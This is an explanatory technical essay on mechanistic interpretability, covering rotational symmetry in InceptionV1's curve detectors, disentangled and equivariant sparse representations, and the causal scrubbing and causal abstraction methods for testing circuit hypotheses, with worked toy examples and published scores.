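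When the features at both ends of a connection rotate, the weight condition leaves one independent pattern of weights for each angle between them. Olah and colleagues show how four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, connect to four later ones. The 16 pairs have only four independent patterns. An early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, in both cases along the tangent of the curve. For two full families of ten, the condition would reduce 100 patterns to 10.

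Olah and colleagues say they picked the four orientations because the weights were clean and the angles were evenly spaced, so the example illustrates the condition but doesn't measure how well the whole layer satisfies it.

### Rotating the stimulus and building rotation in

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested whether the ten neurons are rotated versions of one feature. They rotated images that activate one neuron and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron's response followed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. If the neurons had merely preferred different kinds of photograph, rotating the images would not have produced this pattern.

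They also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations. The equivariance equation therefore describes the broad shape of the responses much better than their fine detail.

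A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), used the core ideas of the learned algorithm to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's curve neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, which would be hard to achieve if the account of the circuit were badly wrong.

If rotated copies are a natural way to organise these features, a network with rotation built in should learn similar features. Olah and colleagues tested this by training a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies each and the other half to be invariant under rotation. In the mixed3b layer, the model learned analogues of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (for sharp curves that stick out) and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction.

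The evidence is that the network learned the same patterns, not that it contains copies of them, because the architecture guarantees the copies. Olah and colleagues call this a successful prediction, and it is a fairly demanding one, but they judged the resemblance by eye. They also did not try to tune the model, and they describe its test accuracy as "abysmal".

They also acknowledge other limits. Researchers still have to find the families, which can mean examining neurons one at a time, and a copy may have slightly different wiring or an exception of its own. Some families are missing copies. The ten curve neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles, so no single rotation turns every neuron into the next, and Z₁₀ is an idealisation. In other families, the transformations don't form a group or don't match any simple change to the image. For example, InceptionV1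 has versions of the same dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and human and dog versions of another feature.

### Disentangled representations, with and without groups

Real inputs vary in several ways at once. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, used groups to define what it means for a representation to keep these variations separate. Let W be the set of states of the world, Z the space of representations and f the map from W to Z, which covers both how a state produces an observation and how the network processes that observation. Suppose that the symmetries of the world form a direct product G = G₁ × … × Gₙ, meaning that an element of G is a free choice of one element from each Gᵢ and that elements from different factors can be applied in either order. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition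 if

- G acts on Z;
- f is equivariant, so f(gw) = g f(w) for every g in G and w in W;
- Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ affects Zᵢ and leaves the other parts alone.

Their example is an object on a grid that wraps around at the edges. It can move horizontally or vertically or change colour, with N possible values of each. A disentangled representation can store the three values as the positions of three clock hands:

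f(x, y, c) = (e^{2πix/N}, e^{2πiy/N}, e^{2πic/N}).

One step to the right turns the first hand by 1/N of a circle and does not move the others. This representation is also linear, because each step multiplies one coordinate by a constant.

Under this definition, no representation can disentangle three-dimensional rotations into rotations about the x, y and z axes. Rotating an object about x and then y generally gives a different result from rotating it about y and then x, so the group is not a direct product of the three kinds of rotation.

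InceptionV1's colour contrast detectors also fail the definition of disentanglement, although Higgins and colleagues do not discuss them. These neurons respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving every hue halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two sides, and so does rotating the image by 180 degrees, so doing both restores the original neuron. If hue changes and rotations acted on separate parts of the representation, they could cancel out only if each did nothing by itself. Each does have an effect, so the family mixes hue with orientation. Olah and colleagues still describe the family in one sentence, so a circuit can evidently be easy to understand without being disentangled.

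The standard also depends on which decomposition someone chooses. Horizontal and vertical position can be treated as one factor or two, and some decompositions even mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural decomposition and leave finding it to future work, suggesting that an agent could discover it by acting. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim, in its title, that learning such representations requires interaction.

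However, an agent's actions often don't form a group. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Algebras of actions in an agent’s representations of the world*, treat two sequences of actions as the same if they have the same result from every state. Under this definition, an agent's moves on a 2 × 2 grid that wraps around form a group of four elements. If one wall is added and blocked moves have no effect, there are 26 elements, and they don't form a group. The agent can still get from any square to any other, but a move towards the wall leaves it in the same square whether it started there or one square back, so no single action undoes the move from every starting point. If the agent cannot select blocked moves, there are 59 elements. The lack of an inverse is more obvious when the agent can eat food but not restore it.

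Dean and colleagues show that equivariance survives. They write a∗w for the result of action a in state w, and require a map η from states to representations to satisfy

η(a∗w) = a∗η(w)

for every action a. This is the old equation without the assumption that actions have inverses. When the available actions depend on the state, they use category theory to replace it with a collection of such conditions. They generalise the definition of disentanglement similarly, and show that each separate part then has its own equivariance condition.

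A family of detectors for snouts of different lengths might fit this framework, since lengthening a snout never makes it short again. But orbits are less useful in this framework. In a group, if x can reach y then y can reach x, so the orbits divide the inputs into classes of interchangeable ones. Uneaten food can become eaten food but not the reverse, so a definition of circuits that relies on interchangeable inputs would need another way to define the classes. Dean and colleagues' work is purely formal, and they list better learning algorithms among the open questions.

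### Missing copies and sparse autoencoders

Superposition is a more concrete explanation for the holes in the curve family. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature in a combination of neurons. A copy that seems to be missing may therefore be spread across several neurons that look unrelated.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover such features. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises the size of the latents or allows only a fixed number of them to be nonzero.

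*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and a third that still responded to both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the third feature and strengthened the other two.

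Higgins and colleagues recall that Gell-Mann used a gap of this kind, in a classification based on symmetry, to predict the Ω⁻ particle in 1962, two years before anyone observed it. The gaps among the curve detectors are a more modest case, and some of them came from looking at the wrong units. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey. The evidence shows which images activate the new features, but not whether later layers use them.

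Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for families. A group crosscoder receives the activations for an untransformed image and must predict the activations for every member of the image's orbit, here under 16 rotations with and without a flip. Each feature's learned direction therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation. Shuffling one feature's blocks and comparing the result with another feature shows whether one is a transformed copy of the other. Comparing the blocks of a single feature reveals its symmetry. A curve's blocks match again only after a rotation of 360 degrees, while a line's match after 180. The features fell into clusters that largely agreed with the families researchers had proposed by hand.

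### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat a rotated feature as a new one, so they may need many directions for what a person would call a single feature. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the assumption behind the method, the linear representation hypothesis, and changes it to allow for symmetry. In its usual form, the hypothesis says that the activation vector ψ(x) is a sum of feature directions Dᵢ, with coefficients zᵢ(x) that are mostly zero:

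ψ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ.

The new version adds that transforming the input by g multiplies the activations by a matrix ρ(g), which depends on g but not on x:

ψ(gx) = ρ(g) ψ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ.

The coefficients stay fixed while the directions turn. A single matrix acts on the whole activation vector, so this reduces the number of directions needed when the entire picture rotates, but two shapes at different angles in the same picture may still need separate directions.

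Training has two independent steps, and each orbit needs one reference image, x. In the first step, the autoencoder receives ψ(gx) and learns to output ψ(x), so every rotated version should produce the same latents. Two alternative versions train the autoencoder to reconstruct ψ(x) and add a penalty for differences between x and gx, one in their latents and the other in their outputs. The second step fits a matrix M so that Mᵖψ(x) predicts ψ(gᵖx), where p is the number of times the basic rotation g is applied. Multiplying the autoencoder's output by Mᵖ then recovers the activations for the rotated image. Groups that include flips need a second matrix.

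The linear assumption fit the data well. For a small convolutional network and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the learned matrix explained 99% of the variance in the transformed activations, compared with 18% when M was the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. For larger pretrained models, the improvement over the identity was smaller (98% against 95% for a vision transformer, 94% against 91% for a galaxy classifier) because their activations hardly changed under rotation.

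The researchers measured how useful the features were by training simple classifiers, called probes, to answer questions about images containing four shapes. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Each autoencoder could activate eight latents at a time, and the probes used reconstructions from up to 16 selected latents. The group consisted of 90-degree rotations and flips. The equivariant column is for the version that penalises differences between latents.

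| What the probe has to detect | Ordinary | Ordinary, four times as wide | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shape | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| A shape in a given orientation | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.836 |
| A shape in a given position | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.599 |
| A shape in a given position and orientation | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.616 |

The gain is large wherever orientation matters and small for shape alone, and the wide ordinary autoencoder does better on position. Some of the gain on orientation may come from the set-up, because choosing the right power of M requires knowing how far an image was rotated. The invariant latents are supposed to discard that information, while the ordinary autoencoder had to encode it on its own.

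The tests on photographs of galaxies and blood cells avoid this problem, because the labels do not depend on orientation and the probes used only the latents. The equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate probes on both, although they tended to reconstruct the activations less accurately than ordinary ones. The paper concludes that accurate reconstruction can be a poor guide to whether features are useful. However, features can be useful for classification without being used by the network, and a method that reconstructs less of the activations may leave out something the network needs.

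### Defining a circuit or describing one

The weight condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for a set of neurons and connections to be a circuit. If we defined a circuit as any set that contains all of its transformed copies and satisfies the condition, the whole network that Olah and colleagues built with 16 rotations would be a circuit. So would a random pattern of weights together with its rotated copies, even if it did nothing useful. The condition isn't necessary because some part of a language model produces the answer when the model recalls the capital of France, even though no group of transformations obviously acts on the input.

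Olah and colleagues first found the families and circuits by inspecting neurons, then used the symmetry to describe many connections with a few templates. Group crosscoders group features automatically but do not trace the connections between layers, and *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* leaves that to future work. The definition by Higgins and colleagues applies to a whole representation, so it cannot identify the components responsible for a behaviour either.

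Symmetry could still be one part of a definition of a circuit. It makes a claim about a circuit easier to refute, because proposing a family of symmetric copies implies how each copy should respond and how its weights should be arranged. It also gives a reason to count the circuits for ten orientations as one mechanism. The definition would also have to specify the behaviour and require evidence that the network depends on these components to produce it. Rotating an image and seeing activity move among ten neurons does not provide that evidence, because the activity would move in the same way even if no later layer used it.

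## Replacing activations to test a claimed invariance

Researchers can test whether later layers use a component by overwriting its activation and checking whether the output gets worse. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) makes this test systematic. It treats a hypothesis about a circuit as a set of permitted swaps, which specify for each component the other inputs that could supply its activation without changing the behaviour. The method makes many permitted swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

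### The parts of a hypothesis

Let D be a dataset and f a function that gives a number for each input, such as the network's loss (its error) on that input. The behaviour to explain is the average of f over D. A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a computational graph that computes f exactly. Researchers may rewrite the network to obtain it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as every input still gives the same result.
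- I is the interpretation graph, whose nodes are steps that a person can understand, such as "a = b?".
- c is the correspondence, which assigns each node of I to a different node of G. Every arrow in I must have a matching arrow in G, and c sends input to input and output to output.

The nodes of G that c reaches, and the matching arrows between them, form a copy of I inside the network. We can take this subgraph to be the circuit. The hypothesis implies that the rest of G carries no information that matters for the behaviour.

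The test considers only whether two inputs give an interpretation node n the same value. If they do, they should be interchangeable for the component c(n). The correspondence does not specify how c(n) encodes that value. Equivalently, applying any permutation of the dataset that preserves n, chosen separately for each component, should not change the behaviour. The method does not require a short list of transformations first, so it also works for behaviours with no obvious symmetry group.

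### The resampling algorithm

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input x from D and start at the output node of I.
2. For the current node n, find the parents of c(n) in G, which are the nodes that feed directly into it.
3. If a parent corresponds to a node p that feeds into n in the interpretation, draw a new input x′ from those in D with p(x′) = p(x). Go back to step 2 with p as the current node and x′ as the reference, and use the result as that parent's activation.
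4. Draw one more input with no restriction, and give all the other parents of c(n) their activations on it.
5. Compute c(n) from these activations. (If n is the input node, return the reference input instead.)

Repeating this for many reference inputs and averaging the results gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed.

Step 3 draws a fresh input at every node, so a single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. In effect, each path through the network has its own copy of the input. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

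Since x comes from D and x′ is a random member of the same level set, x′ on its own also has the distribution D. Each interpretation node therefore receives its usual combinations of values, with their usual frequencies. Redwood Research prove that, of all distributions over the copies of the input that preserve these frequencies, the algorithm samples from the one with the highest entropy (the most random one).

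They then convert the result into a score:

loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_random) / (E_model − E_random) × 100%.

Here E_model is the original network's average loss, and E_random is its average loss with the correct labels shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps leave the average loss unchanged. The score can exceed 100% or be negative.

A network can depend on a component's values being in their normal range, even if those values carry no relevant information about the current input. The test therefore replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input, rather than with zero or its average. This replacement is in the normal range but does not depend on the current input.

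### Three detectors, resampled together or separately

Network A outputs m₀ + m₁ + m₂, where m_k is 1 if a = b = k and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that G treats the three detectors as one node, with value (m₀, m₁, m₂), and that this node corresponds to "a = b?". For an input with a match, the algorithm may replace the triple with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), each of which adds up to 1. For an input without a match, the replacement is always (0, 0, 0). The output is therefore right on all 18 inputs, whichever replacements the algorithm draws.

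Now suppose that the detectors are separate nodes and that each of them represents whether a = b. For an input with a match, the algorithm draws a matching input for each detector separately. A given detector is 1 on two of the six matching inputs, so it receives a 1 with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The sum has these probabilities:

| Sum of the detectors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
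| Probability | 8/27 | 12/27 | 6/27 | 1/27 |

When the input has a match, the output is exactly 1, as it should be, with probability 12/27 = 4/9. Inputs without a match still give 0. They make up two thirds of the dataset, so the network is right with probability 2/3 + (1/3)(4/9) = 22/27, or about 81%.

The score depends on which loss we use. If we count wrong answers, the scrubbed network has a loss of 5/27 and shuffled labels give 12/27, so the hypothesis recovers 7/12 of the loss, about 58%. With squared error, it recovers 50%. If we averaged the output instead, the hypothesis would look perfect, because the expected sum on a matching input is still 1.

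A third hypothesis, that m_k represents whether a and b both equal k, has the right level of detail. On (1, 1, 0), the replacement for m₁ must come from an input with a = b = 1, and the replacement for m₀ must come from an input where a and b are not both 0. Each detector therefore keeps its value, and the output is always right.

Even if the three detectors together represent whether a = b, we can't assume that each one does. Splitting a node adds the claim that its parts can vary independently once the interpreted value is fixed. In Network A they can't, because exactly one detector is on whenever there is a match. We preserve this relationship only if we resample the detectors together. A hypothesis therefore has to specify which activations to resample together as well as what they represent.

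The same question arises for a node's supposedly irrelevant parents. Step 4 uses one random input for all of them because otherwise the result would depend on whether someone drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head.

### Balanced brackets

Redwood Research first applied the method to a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. The model classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like )(. On random strings, its accuracy was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003, compared with a loss of 4.30 for shuffled labels.

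A string is balanced if it has the same number of opening and closing brackets and no suffix (the part from some position to the end) has more opening than closing brackets. Earlier work on the model suggested that two heads check the counts and a third checks the suffixes. The researchers tested this explanation and then added detail to it.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal counts, and a third head checks the suffixes | 88% |
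| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| ... with an account of how the two heads get their information | 88% |
| ... with an account of how the third head gets its information | 77% |
| ... with a corrected account for the third head | 84% |
| ... with the accounts for all three heads | 72% |

The first row shows that a slightly wrong hypothesis can still score fairly well. The hypothesis left out the fact that the two heads check the first bracket, and this omission lowered the score by only five points. Redwood Research note that no one could have spotted the omission from the 88% score alone.

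Their account of the two heads relied on the claim that an earlier head computes the proportion of opening brackets. When they replaced that head's output on this path with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, so the claim was responsible for only four of the 88 points.

The final 72% looks better than it is. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would score about 87% on the same scale. Its loss would be about 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed network. Redwood Research pointed this out in a comment on their results and said they should have reported the comparison in the original post. They still consider the explanation meaningful, partly because the network is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. They expect rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better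 than the constant guess. That is plausible, but they did not report trying it.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Dursley", which the model receives as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". The next time "urs" appears, an induction head attends to the piece that followed it before and predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each piece with the one before it, and the induction head attends to the piece marked "urs" and copies it.

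An attention head compares queries with keys to determine which positions to copy from, and values determine what it copies. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion to the main article, tests what the queries, keys and values depend on in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. In the simplest hypothesis, queries and values depend only on the current token, and keys depend only on the output of the head that marks the previous token.

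| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to the current or previous piece | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three pieces | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Queries and keys also use four first-layer heads without any resampling | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
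| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current piece; keys can use the last three pieces | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account looked much better when its parts were tested one at a time than when they were tested together. The low score did not surprise the researchers. Some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads also guessed the score roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

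The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring hypothesis leaves four heads untouched, so it makes few claims about what they do. The last hypothesis recovers five points less but is more specific, because it treats three of the heads as if they simply passed on the current piece. To test this, the researchers wrote each head's output as the simplified output plus an error, and resampled only the error.

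These scores aren't comparable with those for brackets. Zero here is the loss when the induction heads run on unrelated text (0.213, against 0.160 for the intact model), whereas zero for brackets is the loss with shuffled labels. The hypotheses also differ, because every interpretation node in the induction experiments stands for the component's full value. The induction experiments therefore test which paths matter but hardly test what any component computes.

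### Later use

Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called the negative results its core contribution and said they were part of why the group stopped. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He suspected that few people used it because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

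Others disputed that the method had no influence. One researcher wrote his own version of it and found that a published account of how networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well. Two others used similar tests to check their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. One of the researchers behind ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, said causal scrubbing had inspired it. Shlegeris described Redwood's own results on the indirect object task, the one about John, Mary and the drink, as mediocre. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing among the methods that its general theory unifies.

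In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, so their test doesn't depend on whether trained networks have faithful explanations. They scrubbed the graph under a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Swapping x₀ and x₁, which changes none of the intermediate sums, left the loss at about 0. Other changes increased the loss, and the increase was larger when the hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong. Causal scrubbing therefore ranks hypotheses sensibly in at least one case where we know the answer.

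### Errors that cancel

The same researchers also found false hypotheses that pass the test. In one example, the input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum. The graph computes the sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis falsely implies that the last number doesn't matter. Resampling that number leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, a 1 becomes a −1 and the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time, a −1 becomes a 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

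Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input would expose this mistake, and Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs. Redwood Research used the average because part of what a network does is noise. If the test compared every output, a hypothesis would have to explain the noise too, and even a network with random weights would need a detailed explanation.

Critics answered that effects that average out on one dataset may matter on another. Their argument seems stronger for choosing between candidate circuits, because components with quite different functions can have the same average effect on the loss. If the goal is only to explain why a model has low loss on a given dataset, the average is the right measure.

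Looking at individual inputs does not catch every cancellation. Suppose three components all compute the same quantity s(x), and the output is s(x) + s(x) − s(x). A hypothesis that mentions only the first component treats the other two as irrelevant, so the algorithm runs both on the same random input x′. They contribute s(x′) − s(x′) = 0, and the output is exactly right on every input, even though one of the omitted components opposes the behaviour.

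Trained networks contain opposing parts too. In the circuit for the indirect object task, heads called negative name movers reduce the probability of the correct name. These heads may be useful elsewhere by counteracting a heuristic that doesn't always apply, but on a dataset where it always applies, they only do harm. If a hypothesis leaves them out, resampling their activations removes the harm and improves the score, which can offset the loss from other parts the hypothesis omits.

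Resampling can also reduce noise. If an error consists of two identical halves, drawing the halves from different inputs halves its variance. A similar effect raised the score for the bracket hypothesis from 77% to 81% when the researchers split the third head's input at each position into separately resampled terms, and to 84% when they split it more finely. The scrubbed network had lost some evidence that strings were unbalanced, and Redwood Research concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

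A false hypothesis can even make a scrubbed model give correct answers that the original model can't compute. Redwood Research describes a game in which the model must give the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. In easy rounds it guesses, and in hard rounds, where mistakes are heavily penalized, it answers "I don't know". Suppose we falsely hypothesize that the model computes the correct bit in hard rounds. The algorithm may then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the guess happened to equal that bit. Half of the "I don't know" answers become correct, so the scrubbed model outperforms the original.

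As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis and measuring how much the score changes. In the three-component example, the adversary could add the component with the minus sign. The output would become s(x) − s(x) + s(x′) = s(x′), which doesn't depend on the current input, and the score would drop sharply. However, the adversary may want to add detail that requires a different rewriting of the network, and nobody has worked out how to combine two hypotheses whose graphs are incompatible.

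### How strict the test should be

Nanda liked the method but worried that it is too strict about what counts as a circuit. The account of the third bracket head illustrates his concern. The algorithm drew a separate string for each of up to 40 positions, and a false sign of imbalance at any one of them could turn a confident "balanced" into a confident "unbalanced". A description that was nearly right at every position could therefore do badly overall.

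*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the hypothesis describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The motion is chaotic, so tiny rounding differences eventually become large, and causal scrubbing completely rejects a hypothesis that most people would call an excellent explanation. The paper discusses an alternative that compares one step at a time, so errors don't accumulate.

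The method is also strict about individual swaps. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as brightness, two inputs are interchangeable only if their brightness is exactly equal, although nearly equal values would probably work too. Redwood Research acknowledge that it is inconsistent to require exact agreement in the swaps but accept imperfect scores. They experimented with a version in which a hypothesis assigns each swap a probability, but did not resolve how to combine hypotheses in that version.

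The test is lenient in other respects because it uses only swaps that leave every value in the interpretation unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for causal abstraction, also covers swaps that should change the answer.

A low score could be treated as a measurement rather than a reason to reject the explanation, but someone would then have to interpret it. One author later said that their biggest regret about the project was believing that the numbers were easy to interpret. The suggested way forward was to search for explanations with high scores and judge them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

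### Dependence on the data

A hypothesis permits swaps only between inputs in the dataset, so the choice of dataset affects what the test can detect. For example, we can treat the detectors in Network A as one node and keep only the nine inputs in which c is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis that the detectors represent c then permits exactly the same swaps as the hypothesis that they represent whether a = b. The hypothesis about c therefore recovers 100% of the loss even though the network never uses c, but it would fail if the dataset included all 18 inputs.

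If two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the wrong hypothesis scores only slightly worse, as with the unnoticed check for an opening bracket. How much worse depends on how often the features differ in the dataset. Collecting inputs on which they differ is therefore as important as running the algorithm.

Conversely, a hypothesis may be so specific that no two inputs qualify for a swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a claim about texts with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others. The internet probably contains only one such text, and swapping a text with itself tests nothing. Generating suitable texts would solve this if they were natural enough for the network to process normally.

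### Why passing does not prove a hypothesis

A hypothesis can pass because it permits no swaps. Jenner and colleagues describe an interpretation in which every node retains the whole input. If all inputs differ, each level set contains a single input, so every draw returns the original and any network scores 100%. A hypothesis can also treat the whole bracket classifier as one node that corresponds to whether the string is balanced. This permits swaps between strings with the same label but contains no mechanism. The score therefore does not exclude the whole network as a circuit, and a separate measure of how specific the hypothesis is is needed.

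Even a hypothesis that permits many swaps may not identify which procedure is used. Scheurer and colleagues tested a graph that computes whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, for digits from 1 to 9, with the hypothesis that it computes whether x₀ > x₁. The hypothesis passed perfectly, as it should, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, but this does not show that the graph compares the digits directly. Similarly, the hypothesis "a = b?" fits both the three detectors of Network A and the squared distance d of Network B.

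More detailed hypotheses would distinguish the two networks, except that the method also lets researchers rewrite a network as any graph G that gives the same result on every input. Networks A and B agree on all 18 inputs, so we could use Network A as G for Network B. The hypothesis that m_k represents whether a and b both equal k would then recover 100% of the loss, even though Network B has no such detectors. Redwood Research recognise that some rewrites are unenlightening, such as replacing a network with a lookup table, but they leave researchers to choose sensible ones. A definition of a circuit would have to restrict the choice, perhaps to rewrites that only split or group activations the network computes.

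## Matching a network to an algorithm under interventions

Causal scrubbing tests which inputs are interchangeable for a component, but not how the component encodes its result. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, also maps the component's values to values of a variable in an algorithm. With this mapping, researchers can predict what the network will do when they change the component's values, including when the change should alter the output.

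### The network, the algorithm and the alignment

In this theory, the network and the algorithm are both causal models. A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each one, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. The low-level model L is the network, with one variable per neuron. The high-level model H is the algorithm, usually with far fewer variables.

An alignment between them has two ingredients:

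- A partition sorts the network's variables into cells that don't overlap. Each high-level variable X has its own cell Π_X, and a leftover cell Π_⊥ holds every neuron that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.
- A value map π_X for each X translates the values of its cell into values of X. Every value of X must be the translation of something, but the map may leave some of the cell's values untranslated, such as combinations of activations that no input produces.

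Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches), Y₂ (whether the second pair matches), and then whether Y₁ = Y₂. They hand-built a small network that implements this algorithm. In its first hidden layer, four neurons form the cell for Y₁ and the other four the cell for Y₂.

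The second hidden layer is in the leftover cell because the algorithm has no variable for that stage, even though the output depends on it. An alignment therefore specifies what certain neurons compute, but not which of the remaining neurons the behaviour depends on. A definition of a circuit as a subgraph would have to specify those separately.

### Intervening and translating in either order

Let i be an intervention that sets the neurons in one or more whole cells to particular values. The value maps translate i into an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. They also give a map τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm. If Solve(L_i) is the state that the network reaches under i, then H is a constructive abstraction of L when

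τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every i that ω can translate. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute if they always end in the same place.

For example, suppose the hand-built network receives two pentagons, a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". Suppose we then set the four neurons for Y₂ to the values they had in a run where the second pair was two triangles. In the algorithm, Y₂ changes from false to true, which makes the answer "true", and the network's output also changes to "true". With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The condition holds for all 81² = 6,561 ways to choose an input and a source for one variable, and for all 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose an input and separate sources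 for both.

The equation resembles equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), because we can apply a change before or after the map and get the same result. Here the map is τ, and each change to the network has a counterpart in the algorithm. However, interventions don't form a group, because they lack inverses. Setting a variable to 3 and then to 5 has the same effect as setting it to 5, and no further setting restores the variable's dependence on the input. Dean and colleagues give the example of eating food, which also has no inverse. Without inverses, we can't use orbits to sort states into interchangeable classes.

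Invariance under a group of input transformations differs more from the commuting condition. It concerns changes to the input and predicts that the output will stay the same. The commuting condition also covers changes inside the network, and it often predicts a particular new output. The swaps in causal scrubbing are a special case of the commuting condition in which a cell's old and new values have the same translation.

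### Interchange intervention accuracy

For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version of the condition, in which researchers choose how to compare two states of the algorithm, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. The most common choice is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = E_{i∼P} [ 1{ out(τ(Solve(L_i))) = out(Solve(H_ω(i))) } ].

Here P is a probability distribution over interchange interventions, "out" keeps only the output, and 1{…} is 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. IIA is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If every swap takes its values from the input the network is already processing, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is just how often the two outputs match without interventions.

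We can calculate it for Network A from the toy example. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, "a = b?", and we assign it the single detector m₁. There are 18 × 18 = 324 ways to choose a base input and a source input. After we replace the base's m₁ with the source's, the network outputs m₀ + m₂ from the base plus m₁ from the source, while the algorithm outputs 1 if the source contains a match. They agree on 212 of the 324 pairs, or about 65%.

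Like the loss recovered in causal scrubbing, this score needs a baseline. A network that always output 0 would agree on 67%, because two thirds of the sources contain no match, so the score may not indicate partial success. If we assign all three detectors to the variable instead, the score is 100%.

### A perfect score without a map of values

Now suppose the algorithm computes the distance D = |a − b| and then outputs 1 if D = 0 and 0 otherwise. We assign all three detectors of Network A to D.

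For any base and source, the network's output after the swap is the sum of the source's detectors, which is 1 if the source contains a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm takes D from the source and outputs the same value. The outputs agree on all 324 pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

But Network A doesn't compute a distance. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have D = 1 and D = 2, yet the detectors are (0, 0, 0) on both. A value map would have to translate (0, 0, 0) into both 1 and 2, so no exact value map exists. In a remark on constructing value maps from inputs, Geiger and colleagues write that the abstraction relation fails for an alignment if two inputs give a cell the same value but give the high-level variable different values.

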